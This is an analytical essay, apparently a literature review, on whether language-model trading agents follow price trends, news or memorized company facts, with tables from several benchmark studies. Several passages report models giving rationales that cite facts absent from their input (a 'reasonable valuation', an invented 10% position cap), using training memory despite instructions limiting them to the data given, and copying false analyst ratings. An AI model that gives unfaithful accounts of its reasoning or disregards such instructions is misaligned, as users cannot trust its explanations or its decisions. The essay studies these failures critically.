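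These results contradict any general claim that models ignore news, but they don't show how much of it the models read. The news score is a number in the prompt, so a model could buy the stocks with the highest scores without reading the headlines. One comparison suggests that the models do more than follow the score. GPT-5.6 Luna sorted the headlines by type, and Wang then counted how often each model bought stocks it didn't already hold, depending on the news in the prompt.

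| Model | Good earnings or guidance news | Other good news | No good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.3% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

All five models preferred news about earnings and guidance (a company's own forecast of its results) to other good news, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, as a fundamental analyst would. But these figures come from raw percentages, which aren't adjusted for price or news score. Share prices tend to jump after good earnings, and earnings headlines may also contain more of the words that raise the news score, so some of the preference could come from the price or the score. Wang also did not check the labels by hand.

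### Selling on weak prices

The same models used different criteria for selling. In all nine combinations, they tended to sell the holdings that were furthest below their highest price of the past year. A lower news score made a sale more likely in six of the nine, but the effect was never significant.

A higher sale rate after bad news doesn't show that a model is reacting to the headlines. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sold 31.4% of their holdings that had a bad headline in the previous three days, and 20.3% of the rest. But they sold stocks with bad news at almost the same rate in runs where Wang hid the headlines. Companies with bad news tend to have falling prices, and the prices were still in the prompt.

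Ouyang and Sui's simulated traders seem to have done the opposite, since they were more likely to sell a stock that had risen above its purchase price. Both findings can be true, because a stock can be well above what the model paid and still far below last year's peak. The simulated traders also had only one stock to trade, so they could not swap a weak stock for a stronger one.

The regression also leaves out any fall that hits all stocks equally, and the model's decision to hold less stock overall, because Wang compares each stock with the others on the same day. That overall holding changed sharply in the 2020 crash, from an average of 69% of the agents' money when the market peaked on 19 February to 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. It was back to only 42% by the end of June, when most of the recovery was over. The agents sold after prices fell and bought back after they rose, as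 a trend follower would.

The two models that Wang reran without headlines retreated at least as far, so the terrible news of March 2020 may not be needed to explain the retreat. Their prompts still contained a summary of the market, including the index's trend, a measure of expected volatility, and a label such as "risk-off". So a model might choose a stock for its news and still base how much it invests on the market's recent direction.

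### Which price features models prefer

KTD-FIN, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built on Chinese stocks, contains only prices and volumes, so it can show what kind of price history models tend to pick, but not whether they would neglect news. In the main comparison, ten models traded shares of the 300 companies in a large Chinese index from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden.

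Zhu and colleagues look at what the models held rather than at each order. For every trading day, they calculate the portfolio's exposure to a feature *k*:

$$E_{k,t} = \sum_i w_{i,t}\, x_{i,k,t-1}$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the share of the portfolio in stock *i*, and $x_{i,k,t-1}$ is the stock's earlier score on the feature, in standard deviations from the average stock. A portfolio with 60% in a stock that scores +2 and 40% in one that scores −0.5 has an exposure of +1. They then average over days and models, and do the same for eighteen conventional forecasting models trained on earlier Chinese data.

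| Feature of the stocks held | Language models | Trained forecasting models |
|---|---|---|
| Intraday momentum | +1.06 | −0.12 |
| Closeness to the past year's high | +0.77 | +0.80 |
| Twelve-month momentum without the latest month | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| Overnight return | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Volatility over 60 days | +0.23 | −0.66 |
| Difficulty of trading the stock | −0.32 | −0.34 |

Intraday momentum generally refers to a stock's gains between the day's open and close. An exposure of +1.06 means the average holding was about one standard deviation above the average stock on this measure, or ahead of roughly 85% of stocks if the scores followed a bell curve. The trained models' exposure was slightly negative. The two groups hardly differed on the standard momentum measure, and both held stocks near their yearly highs. Both groups thus favored long-run winners, but the language models also favored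 volatile stocks that had moved recently.

This resembles the earlier results for anonymous return series, where GPT-4o and Qwen put most weight on the latest week or month. It also fits Wang's finding about selling, because an agent that sells stocks far below their highs is left with those near their highs. But exposures reflect everything a model holds, including shares that rose after it bought them. An average over ten models can also hide one that behaves differently.

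How the models obtained data may have contributed to the tilt. The opening prompt contained only the account and the rules, so a model had to request market data through six tools, one of which ranks stocks by a feature the model chooses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, Step-3.5-Flash checked the state of the market and then requested the fifteen stocks with the highest 20-day returns. It put 10% of the portfolio in the first stock on the list, which had gained 33.6%. This screen excluded any stock with a poor month before the model compared candidates. None of the nine features in the study is a 20-day return, so a habit of screening on it would probably show up in related features, such as intraday momentum.

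### What agents cite

Agents' written reasons, like their trades, are evidence of what they act on. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) let 21 models manage two portfolios in real time for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. One held fifteen large US stocks and cash, and the other held bets on Polymarket, a website where people wager on events such as a ceasefire or a recession. The stock prompt listed about ten days of closing prices for each company, then headlines and short summaries from the previous three days, then the agent's past allocations.

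Another language model read each day's explanation and marked whether it referred to news, price history or the existing portfolio. One explanation could refer to all three. In both markets, the explanations referred to news most often, then price history, then the portfolio. The stock traders referred to price trends more than the Polymarket traders did, often using the phrase "price momentum".

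Like Wang's regression, the ranking gives news a large role, but it is weaker evidence. The stock prompt included the instruction to "consider market momentum and fundamentals", so models that mention momentum may simply be repeating the instruction. The prompt also included a request for a "brief explanation about why this allocation improves return rate", so the models may have argued for the portfolio rather than explained how they chose it. A count of mentions also doesn't separate the input that decided the matter from one that the model added for completeness. In the runs that Wang used as the baseline for the news experiments, news was the stated reason for only 29% of decisions. That figure comes from a short field attached to each order, so the difference may be due as much to the format as to the models.

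One episode shows how hard the citations are to interpret. In late August, large technology shares rallied, and the models' average share of cash fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. GPT-4.1 explained its larger positions in Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta by "strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment". The headlines may well have supported this, but a model that follows price trends would have bought the same shares and could have quoted the same headlines. When the market dropped sharply on 10 October, most models moved back into cash.

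The effect of news was easier to isolate on Polymarket, where the models had no price trend to follow. On 13 October, after two hopeful headlines about the war in Ukraine, most models switched from betting against a ceasefire in 2025 to betting on one, although the market price barely moved. Yu and colleagues judge that the headlines had little bearing on a ceasefire and that the models overreacted, so responding to news can involve as little analysis as following a price.

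Yu and colleagues also tested whether the decisions depended on current information, by recalculating the returns as if every portfolio had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by up to about 2%. On stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved them. They conclude that the agents are not guessing at random. The Polymarket result supports this better than the stock result does. Because the delay makes both prices and news out of date, the test can't separate their effects.

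### Arguments for and against the trend

A prompt can also present the trend as an argument in words instead of a column of numbers. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong cases for buying and selling a stock and recorded which case each model followed. The stocks came from 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not among the six, invented the evidence, and every item predicted either a 5% rise or a 5% fall in the price. The six models had to answer "buy" or "sell".

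To test investment styles, Lee and colleagues used prompts that set a momentum argument against a contrarian one, which holds that the recent trend will reverse. Momentum favours buying a stock that has risen and the contrarian view favours selling it, with the positions swapped for a stock that has fallen. Each view was used equally often for buying and for selling, so a model that tended to buy would not appear to favour either view. A view won when the model's answer agreed with it. Lee and colleagues report the gap between the two win rates, and the contrarian share in the table is derived from that gap.

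| Model | Decisions won by the contrarian view | *p*-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | below 0.001 |
| Mistral-24B | 65% | 0.579 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 0.690 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the model had no preference. All six models leaned towards the contrarian view, four of them significantly. Mistral's gap is wider than DeepSeek's, yet its *p*-value is larger and far from significant. That would not happen if every model had made the same number of decisions, so perhaps some models gave fewer usable answers. The agreement in direction across all six models is more convincing than any single model's result.

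Lee and colleagues then strengthened the case against each model's preference. Both sides kept the same number of arguments, but those against the preference predicted a larger price change, up to 15% instead of 5%. A model that added up the predictions would switch every time. Most switched in fewer than 60% of cases even at 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had almost no initial preference, switched most often. Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The models may instead have been right to trust a forecast of a 15% move less than one of 5%, particularly when the evidence is invented, but that would not explain why those with stronger preferences switched less often.

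Another test varied the number of arguments for and against the models' preferences about industries and company size. The models almost always changed their answer when the prompt contained only opposing arguments, but did so much less often when it included even a minority of supporting ones. Lee and colleagues warn that a model could likewise rely on only one side when a stock's price indicators are bad and its news is good. This is plausible, but their prompts used written arguments for both sides, so they didn't test it.

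The models' preferences about companies are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The score for each stock, based on ten repetitions, is

$$\pi = \left| \frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{10} \right|$$

The score is an absolute value, so nine buys and one sell give 0.8, as do one buy and nine sells. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, so its answers about large companies were more consistent. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies, but the score doesn't distinguish consistent buying from consistent selling. Ten coin flips would give about 0.25 on average, so GPT-4.1's scores of 0.40 to 0.43 are not far above chance. The invented events also differed from company to company, so a consistent answer may reflect one persuasive event as much as an opinion of the company.

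### Contrarian in words, extrapolating in numbers

The contrarian preference is surprising because models in the forecasting experiments expected recent winners to keep winning. Two model families appear in both sets of results. Qwen3-32B extrapolated from the latest month's return, while the larger Qwen3-235B sided with the contrarian argument in 84% of decisions. GPT-4o ranked stocks almost entirely by their latest week, while GPT-4.1 chose the contrarian side 70% of the time. Nobody has shown both behaviors in the same model. The tasks also differ in more than their format, since a contrarian who expects a reversal over the coming months could still expect the trend to last another week.

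If the contrast is real, it may come from the kind of text each prompt resembles, though neither study tests this explanation. A model given a list of returns may simply continue the sequence. A written debate about a stock resembles investment commentary, where "the shares have risen too far" is a common and respectable argument. A gap between what a model endorses and how it handles numbers would not be new, since GPT-4o could explain extrapolation bias when asked and still extrapolated.

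A model's stated investment philosophy is therefore a poor guide to how it uses price data. An investor who asked GPT-4.1 to weigh momentum against value might well get a contrarian answer, and could wrongly conclude that its stock ratings don't follow price trends. "Momentum bias" is also too broad a label, because models may favor the trend in a table of returns, the contrarian view in an argument, and good news when choosing what to buy from a prompt that contains prices, news and fundamentals.

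### Fundamentals

These studies mostly leave out company accounts. Wang's prompts included earnings only in headlines, and Zhu and colleagues supplied no business information. Yu and colleagues required their agents to consider fundamentals but gave them no financial statements. Lee and colleagues used fictional evidence. Chen and colleagues added accounting figures to some of their ranking contests but did not measure how GPT-4o responded to them.

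Wang mentions two systems that use fundamentals. StockBench is a benchmark whose agents trade on prices, fundamentals and news, and MarketSenseAI selects stocks from news, fundamentals and economic data. To learn whether a model acts on the fundamentals it receives, a researcher would need to add earnings growth, debt and valuation to the decision regression as separate variables.

Those columns would be hard to interpret. US companies publish accounts four times a year, so a model that decides every week is given the same figures about a dozen times in a row. Valuation ratios also contain the share price, so when a stock rises 25% and its earnings stay the same, its price-earnings ratio rises 25% too. A model that avoids stocks with high ratios would then make many of the same choices as one that avoids recent winners. Earnings growth is a better test, especially in conflict cases like stocks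 A and B, because it doesn't automatically move with the share price.

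## How explanations come to cite facts the model was not given

A model can write about a company's fundamentals even when it has received only price and volume data. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a model given only such data cited strong "fundamental support" when it bought "asset_0017". That remark must have come from the model's training. The model may have recognised a company and remembered something about it, or repeated a common phrase from investment writing. Zhu and colleagues hid names and dates in some runs but not others, which helps to separate these two sources.

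### The same data with and without names

Step-3.5-Flash traded in these runs with names and dates shown, with only names hidden, with only dates hidden, and with both hidden. To hide them, a program between the model and the market data replaces each stock with an alias and each date with a day count. When the model requests figures on asset_0006, the program looks up the real stock and returns its figures under the alias. Returns and volatility are still calculated from the original prices, so hiding the names doesn't change them. The aliases stay the same throughout a run and change between runs.

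Zhu and colleagues print three or four of the model's reasons for each condition. The table quotes one reason for a purchase from each. A drawdown is a fall from a recent peak.

| Company names | Dates | From the model's reason for buying |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | "Kweichow Moutai, liquor leader; low volatility (0.0234)" |
| Shown | Hidden | "low valuation, high safety margin" |
| Hidden | Shown | "current valuation is reasonable" |
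| Hidden | Hidden | "20-day return +27.4%, low volatility 0.0255, and small drawdown -3.8%" |

With names shown, the reasons mixed price figures with descriptions of the business. The model called Yangtze Power a "defensive utility" and said a chip maker would benefit from an expected recovery in its industry. Hiding only the dates made little difference. The model still wrote about the rare-earth sector when it had only a ticker, the code that identifies a listed share, to indicate the business. With only the names hidden, these descriptions disappeared, but all three printed reasons still contained a vague remark about valuation or fundamentals. With both names and dates hidden, the reasons cited only returns and their ranks, volatility, drawdown and losses on existing holdings.

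In every run with market data, the instructions limited the model to the information provided. The model evidently still used information from its training about named companies.

The fourteen printed reasons are hand-picked examples from one model, covering different stocks on different days. They show that the model can write this way but not how often it does. One of them is also weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues suggest. When shown names and dates, the model mentioned that a chip maker's shares had risen by the daily limit on 18 October. Zhu and colleagues think it could not have learned this from the price data. But one of the tools returns daily prices, so if those prices came with dates, the model could have seen the jump there.

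Two of the reasons, including one given with both names and dates hidden, refer to a 10% cap on any single stock, but the published instructions set no limit on concentration. Either these runs had different rules, or the model made up the cap as well.

### Remembering companies and remembering prices

Zhu and colleagues also ran a test in which the model received no market data, only a list of stocks and the state of its account. It could trade on any view it had of a stock, or do nothing if it had no basis for a decision. It traded when the stocks had their real tickers, for a median return of −0.16%, but held cash and earned zero when they had aliases. It had no prices to follow, so the trades must have come from what it had learned about the companies in training.

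Memory was thus enough to make the model trade when it had no other information. It is less clear how much memory matters when models also have market data. When Step-3.5-Flash could look up prices, its median return was about the same with names and dates shown (−2.11%) as with both hidden (−1.83%). Claude Opus 4.7 traded over three times as much when names and dates were hidden, while two other models traded only about a tenth more.

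A company description that a model recalls from training, such as that Kweichow Moutai makes liquor, may be true and even useful, though a recalled valuation can be years out of date. Recalling how the share price later moved is a bigger problem in tests on old data, because it lets a model make the right trade without analysing anything.

Wang measured this kind of memory by asking models, without giving them any data, how named US stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the guesses put the moves in the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.69, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24 and the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06. GPT-5.6 Luna also got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff,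 its score fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so it may have had no knowledge of those moves.

GPT-5.6 Luna did not seem to use this memory when forecasting from data. When Wang gave it the same data with and without names and asked about the next 20 days, its forecasts were slightly worse with the names. Names did affect the trading agents, mainly by making them hold more stock. In 38 of 43 pairs of runs, the agent given real names was more exposed to the overall market than the agent without them.

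### A third explanation for a good trade

If an agent makes a profitable purchase in an old market, it may have followed the trend, analysed the company or remembered what happened. The rationale can read the same in each case. Hiding the names and moving to events after the training cutoff should affect the explanations differently:

| What the agent relies on | Expected effect of hiding names and dates | Expected effect of testing after the cutoff |
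|---|---|---|
| The recent price trend | None | None |
| Analysis of the data in the prompt | None, if the data stay intact | None |
| General knowledge of the company | Advantage shrinks | Little change |
| Memory of later prices | Advantage shrinks | Advantage disappears |

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, applied both checks to 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Shortly before each announcement, an agent could bet on whether the stock would beat the market. Depending on the version, the agent read recent headlines, prices, the results of similar companies and other public data. It made every decision twice, once with names and dates shown and once with them hidden.

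In a separate probe, GPT-5.6 Luna received only the ticker and the dates, so it had nothing but memory to rely on. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Over the whole sample it was right 57.9% of the time, while no agent that read the data did better than 54.5%.

The fall from 59.2% to 53.3% is weak evidence by itself, because only 137 of the announcements came after the cutoff and a six-point gap could easily be chance. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash gives a clearer result, because Wang can compare its named and blind decisions on the same announcements. Before the cutoff, the named version earned about 0.30 percentage points more per announcement than the blind one, after adjusting for factor exposures. After the cutoff, it earned 0.22 points less. This is the pattern to expect if the model remembered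 later prices. But the named and blind versions of the other three models never differed by more than 0.07 points, so the paper's title overstates its results. GPT-5.6 Luna is again among the models that gained little from names, even though the probe shows it remembered some outcomes.

Wang also let agents decide whether to buy after 409 share price falls of at least 3% on bad news. Real company names improved the choices in six of eight comparisons, but for the agents that reasoned in several steps, this advantage didn't shrink after the training cutoff. On falls after the cutoff, Claude Haiku 4.5's purchases did 2.4 points better over 20 days when it was given the names, though this estimate is very imprecise. It can't have memorized those outcomes, so the names may have helped by indicating what sort of company each one was.

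### Whether a model can see through an alias

Blind runs are useful only if the model can't work out which company it is looking at. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that it often can, and that no test on old data can fully separate skill from memory. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, trained on everything up to its cutoff, and $\theta_t$ for the weights it would have had if training had stopped at an earlier date *t*. The model answers a question *Q* by choosing the answer *y* with the highest score *S*. A fair test of a forecast made at date *t* needs the first of these answers, but the researcher can only observe the second:

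$$y^*_t = \arg\max_y S_{\theta_t}(y; Q) \qquad\qquad y = \arg\max_y S_{\theta}(y; Q)$$

A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong answer doesn't rule out memory either, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who did not know the outcome.

Instructions can't solve this, because they leave the model's parameters $\theta$ unchanged. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o in its general instructions to ignore everything after 2010. For 98% of later quarters, it still correctly judged whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5%, compared with 40% of quarters after its real cutoff. When they repeated the instruction in the question, the model refused to answer for most later quarters.

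They then tested aliases on chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls, after removing names, numbers, places and dates. One of these texts still mentioned a retail division, design centers and a large order from an unnamed place. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The table shows how often the models named the right company from different inputs. The last row comes from Zhu and colleagues, who asked ten models to identify stocks from the data in their blind runs.

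| Input with names removed | Companies | Correct company |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement of an earnings call | Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| Opening statement of an earnings call | Large companies | 66% |
| Opening statement of an earnings call | Small companies | 31% |
| At least ten headlines from one month | Largest tenth | 56% |
| A single headline | Largest tenth | 7.5% |
| Prices and volumes | 300 large Chinese companies | 3.0% at most |

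A single headline reveals even less than the table suggests. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare the 7.5% with the 1.4% expected from random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their aliases work, because no model identified both the stock and the date in more than 1.5% of cases. They counted a success if the stock was among five guesses and the guessed date was within seven trading days of the real one. The results are less reassuring when stocks and dates are scored separately, because the best model at identifying stocks succeeded 10.2% of the time, against 1.4% by chance, and the best at identifying dates succeeded 16.0% of the time, against 1.9% by chance. A model that identifies only the date might still use training data showing that Chinese stocks soared in the autumn of 2024, and could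 do well by buying almost any of them.

The difference between text and numbers probably explains most of the disagreement. A company's statement describes what it sells and to whom, whereas many stocks have similar return histories. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply as it received less text, and the newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested did worse still with numbers alone. However, the two studies cover different markets, and neither gave the same model both kinds of input about the same companies. If the explanation is right, models can identify companies more easily in Wang's blind runs than in those of Zhu and colleagues, because Wang's include headlines. To make identification harder, Wang also masks well-known products and executives and rescales the dollar amounts per share.

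A model that recognises a company may not know what happened to it next. GPT-4o often identified large companies from a month of headlines, but over the whole sample its guesses at the date were wrong by an average of 55 months, which is too imprecise for it to recall the following week's price. Recognising the company is still enough for the model to add a description of its business to the rationale.

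Lopez-Lira and colleagues rightly warn that an alias hasn't necessarily worked just because the model can't name the company, since the model might still use the company's industry. Their evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o, given headlines reduced to an anonymous one-sentence argument, placed 62% of consumer companies in the right one of five industry groups. But it did worse than chance on three of the other four groups, so it may simply have answered "consumer" too often.

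### Phrases with no company behind them

The model wrote "current valuation is reasonable" about a company given an alias. The phrase is unlikely to come from memory of a particular company, because it contains nothing specific to any business. In two of the three reasons from runs with only the names hidden, the favourable remark follows a "despite" clause, with the model buying one stock despite weaker short-term momentum and another despite a sharp drawdown. Investment writing often sets a strength against a risk, and here the favourable remark supplied a strength that the figures did not.

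The instructions may have encouraged this. They referred to tools for news, reports and announcements, but none of the six tools provided any. A model given such instructions might write as if it had read some.

It is harder to explain why the phrases disappeared when the dates were also hidden, since a date doesn't indicate whether a share is cheap. A real date may make the prompt look more like market commentary, but with three examples from one condition and four from the other, the difference may also be due to chance. Counting the phrases across all the recorded orders would be more informative.

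Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested more generally whether models see connections that the evidence doesn't support. They gave nine models and about a hundred people per task some adapted psychology experiments. In one, participants read 36 statements about two companies and chose one to invest in. The larger company had 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable reports, and the smaller had 8 and 4. Because two thirds of the reports are favourable for both, Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct result and measure the illusion as

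$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} - \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the share of participants, or of a model's repeated answers, that choose the smaller company. *D* was 0.10 for people and 0.19 for the average model. The models varied widely, from 0.44 for GPT-3.5 to −0.16 for Gemma-2-9b, which tended to choose the smaller company. GPT-5.2 had a *D* of 0.07, which was not significantly different from zero.

Choosing the larger company isn't necessarily a mistake, because 24 reports are better evidence than 12. An investor who initially considers every rate of favourable reports equally likely would expect a rate of (16 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 65.4%, for the larger company and (8 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 64.3%, for the smaller. One of the control experiments is more convincing evidence of a mistake, because it gave the larger company only 14 favourable reports against 8 unfavourable ones, which lowers its expected rate to 62.5%.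 GPT-4o still chose it 65% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%.

Another task is closer to writing a stock rationale. People and models read two stories and rated from 1 to 7 whether two events in each were connected, such as a surge of emails and a later decision about a promotion, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37, with GPT-5.2 at 6.24. When the order of events was reversed in both stories, so that the emails came after the decision, GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55. It therefore responded to clear evidence against a connection, but was too confident when the evidence was ambiguous. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but their average was still 11% higher than people's.

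This preference for a coherent story over an uncertain record is also called narrative bias. It could affect a stock rationale even if every fact in it is correct. Suppose a share rises 8% in the week after a company reports higher sales. A model may write that investors rewarded the growth, although the whole market might have risen that week. The price and sales figures would be correct, but the claim that one caused the other would be unsupported. Mai and colleagues did not test stock recommendations, so it remains unknown how often models make this mistake in practice.

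### What an unsupported reason proves

If a system has no earnings data and its rationale calls a valuation reasonable, that claim has no basis in the input, and a reader can disregard it without further testing. But the unsupported claim doesn't show that price momentum drove the recommendation. When the model in the study by Zhu and colleagues sold part of its holding in "asset_0004", it gave three reasons: the stock had risen 23.7% in 20 days, its valuation was "now elevated", and the position exceeded the supposed 10% cap. The valuation remark is unsupported, but the sale could still have resulted from the cap or from the rise, and selling because a stock has risen is the opposite of following the trend.

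When a system supplies company accounts, a model might base its decision on them and still add an invented remark about something else.

The numerical reasons the model gave when names and dates were hidden may not be faithful either. It cited the 20-day return of 27.4% in the table, the low volatility, and the small drawdown. All three were in the data, and any one of them might have been enough for it to buy the stock.

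## Why a report built on the price trend reads like analysis

A rating based on the price trend is harder to spot when every fact in its rationale comes from the prompt, because an analyst would often have given the same rating.

### How often a trend follower and an analyst disagree

Suppose a trend follower and an analyst each give every stock a score, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. If both scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and their correlation is $\rho$, the share of stocks on which the two disagree is

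$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from geometry. With both scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the analyst's score is $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where *X* is the trend follower's score and *Z* is independent of it. If each stock is plotted as a point (*X*, *Z*), it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. *X* and *Y* change sign at two different straight lines through the origin. The scores have opposite signs in two of the four wedges these lines form. Each of those two wedges has an angle of $\arccos\rho$, so together they take up $2\arccos\rho$ of the full circle of $2\pi$.

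For a correlation of 0.6, the angle is 0.927 radians and the share is 29.5%. A trend follower and an analyst would therefore give the same rating in about 21 of 30 ordinary reports, and only the other nine help tell them apart.

| Correlation | Stocks on which they disagree | Useful reports out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 59.7% | 18 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 15 |
| 0.3 | 40.3% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 9 |
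| 0.9 | 14.4% | 4 |

The 0.6 is only an example, and the real figure depends on what the analyst looks for. An analyst who wants growing earnings will often agree with the trend, but one who wants cheap shares may disagree with it more than half the time, because a rise in price makes a share more expensive.

Many of the disagreements are also marginal, with one score just above zero and the other just below. With a correlation of 0.6, only about 0.34% of stocks, or fewer than two in a list of 500, have one score more than one standard deviation above zero and the other more than one standard deviation below. Anyone who wants clear conflicts has to search for them or construct them.

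Stocks A and B are conflict cases because their prices and earnings moved in opposite directions. If a program buys A and sells B, that is some evidence that it follows the price, though an analyst might occasionally do the same. But an analyst who sides with the trend in one conflict case out of four would do so five times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Five conflict cases can therefore be better evidence of whether a program follows the price than dozens of ordinary reports, although they don't show how often its everyday ratings would differ from an analyst's.

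### Good news and rising prices arrive together

The two scores correlate partly because of timing. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, measured when prices move in relation to the news, using 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026. Language models sorted the articles by type and by whether the news was good, bad or neutral. All articles of one type about one stock on one day count as a single event, which gave 1.68 million events. For each day around an event, they calculated the abnormal return

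$$AR_t = r_t - \beta_t\, r_{m,t}$$

where $r_t$ is the stock's return, $r_{m,t}$ is the return of the S&P 500, and $\beta_t$ measures how strongly the stock usually moves with the index. They reversed the sign for bad news, so a positive number always means that the price moved in the direction of the news.

From five days before publication to the close of publication day, the average price moved 0.579% in the direction of the news. A model that reads the headline after the close therefore tends to see a price trend that already agrees with the headline. Twenty days after publication, the cumulative move had shrunk to 0.204%.

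The later decline is less meaningful than it looks. Stocks in this sample drifted below the benchmark whether or not they were in the news. Because 73% of the events that were either good or bad news were good, this general drift looks like prices reversing after good news. After earnings news, prices kept nearly all of their move.

| Type of news | Move from five days before through publication day | Publication day alone |
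|---|---|---|
| Price commentary | +1.55% | +0.43% |
| Company guidance | +1.43% | +0.56% |
| Earnings | +1.41% | +0.42% |
| Analysts' actions | +1.12% | +0.22% |
| Product launches | −0.03% | +0.03% |

About one percentage point of the move in the earnings row came before publication day. Some of that may be anticipation, but journalists also write about stocks because they have moved. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues kept only the first report of each story, the earnings figure fell from 1.41% to 1.02%. Over the same six days, the price had moved 1.07% in the direction of the news for articles on retail-analysis sites, but −0.06% for press wires, which carry companies' own releases. A model given mostly articles from retail-analysis sites may be getting the price trend a second time, as text.

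These averages are small compared with a share's ordinary weekly price movements. They support a positive correlation between news and recent returns, but not one as high as 0.6.

They also suggest how easily a trend follower can find a fact to cite. Of all events, including neutral ones, 57% were good news and 21% were bad. If a prompt contained three independent events about a stock, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was good and a 51% chance that at least one was bad. Real headlines about a company tend to be good or bad together, which lowers both figures, but a trend follower can also cite the company's accounts. A stock that has just risen is also more likely than most to have had good news. A program that buys rising stocks can therefore nearly always find something true to justify the purchase, though it may have to look harder for a reason to sell.

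### Human analysts and recent winners

*Analyzing the Analysts* (Jegadeesh, Kim and colleagues, 2004) found that professional analysts tend to recommend stocks that have recently risen. A simple ranking by past returns would therefore reproduce some of their recommendations, so a rationale that resembles a broker's research may seem to come from similar work even if it follows only the price trend. Analysts' research still has some value, because the paper also found that the quarterly change in their average recommendation predicts returns and seems to contain information missing from many other predictors.

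Valuation explains their ratings less well than one might expect. Bradshaw (2004), whose results Barniv, Hope and colleagues (2009) summarise in *Do Analysts Practice What They Preach and Should Investors Listen?*, compared analysts' ratings of US companies between 1994 and 1998 with residual income valuations. In its general form, this method estimates the value of a share as

$$V_0 = B_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E_t - r B_{t-1}}{(1+r)^t}$$

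where *B* is the book value per share (assets minus debts in the accounts), *E* is forecast earnings, and *r* is the return that shareholders require. If the book value is $50 and shareholders require 10%, the company has to earn $5 a share just to be worth its book value. If it earns $8, the extra $3 adds to the estimate, discounted for the wait.

Bradshaw based the valuations on analysts' own earnings forecasts. Analysts gave better ratings to stocks with a lower estimated value relative to the price, the opposite of what those valuations would recommend. Their ratings agreed more closely with forecasts of long-term growth and with the PEG ratio, which divides the price-earnings ratio by expected earnings growth. By this measure, a share at 25 times earnings with 25% expected growth is no more expensive than one at 10 times earnings with 10% growth. *Analysts stock recommendations earnings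 growth and risk*, which uses US data from 1995 to 2012, also found that companies with higher forecasts of short-term earnings growth got better ratings.

Given these results, a report's resemblance to professional work is weak evidence of fundamental reasoning. A model that buys a recent winner and defends its high price with expected growth matches the professionals in both its choice and its wording. Even stock A would fit the pattern if the report forecast a recovery in earnings. The data are old, though, and the results don't show that analysts are trend followers, since growth is a fundamental.

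### Copying an analyst's rating

A model given an analyst's report in its prompt can also copy the analyst's rating. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested this with 8,868 analyst reports whose first sentence stated a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Models received each report in three versions: as written, without the first sentence, and with a false rating in place of the real one. The table shows how often four of the 19 models agreed with the analyst and how often they adopted the false rating.

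| Model | Agreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the analyst, rating shown | Adopted the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

A model would sometimes match a false rating without copying it. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating, so its own reading of the reports could have matched a false rating at most that often. The other 21 points or so of its match rate are a fair estimate of the least it copied. Gemma-7B's own disagreements could account for its 11.5% match rate, so there is no clear sign that it copied false ratings. The average match rate across all 19 models is 38% in the results table, although Hu and Zhao put it at about 30% in their text.

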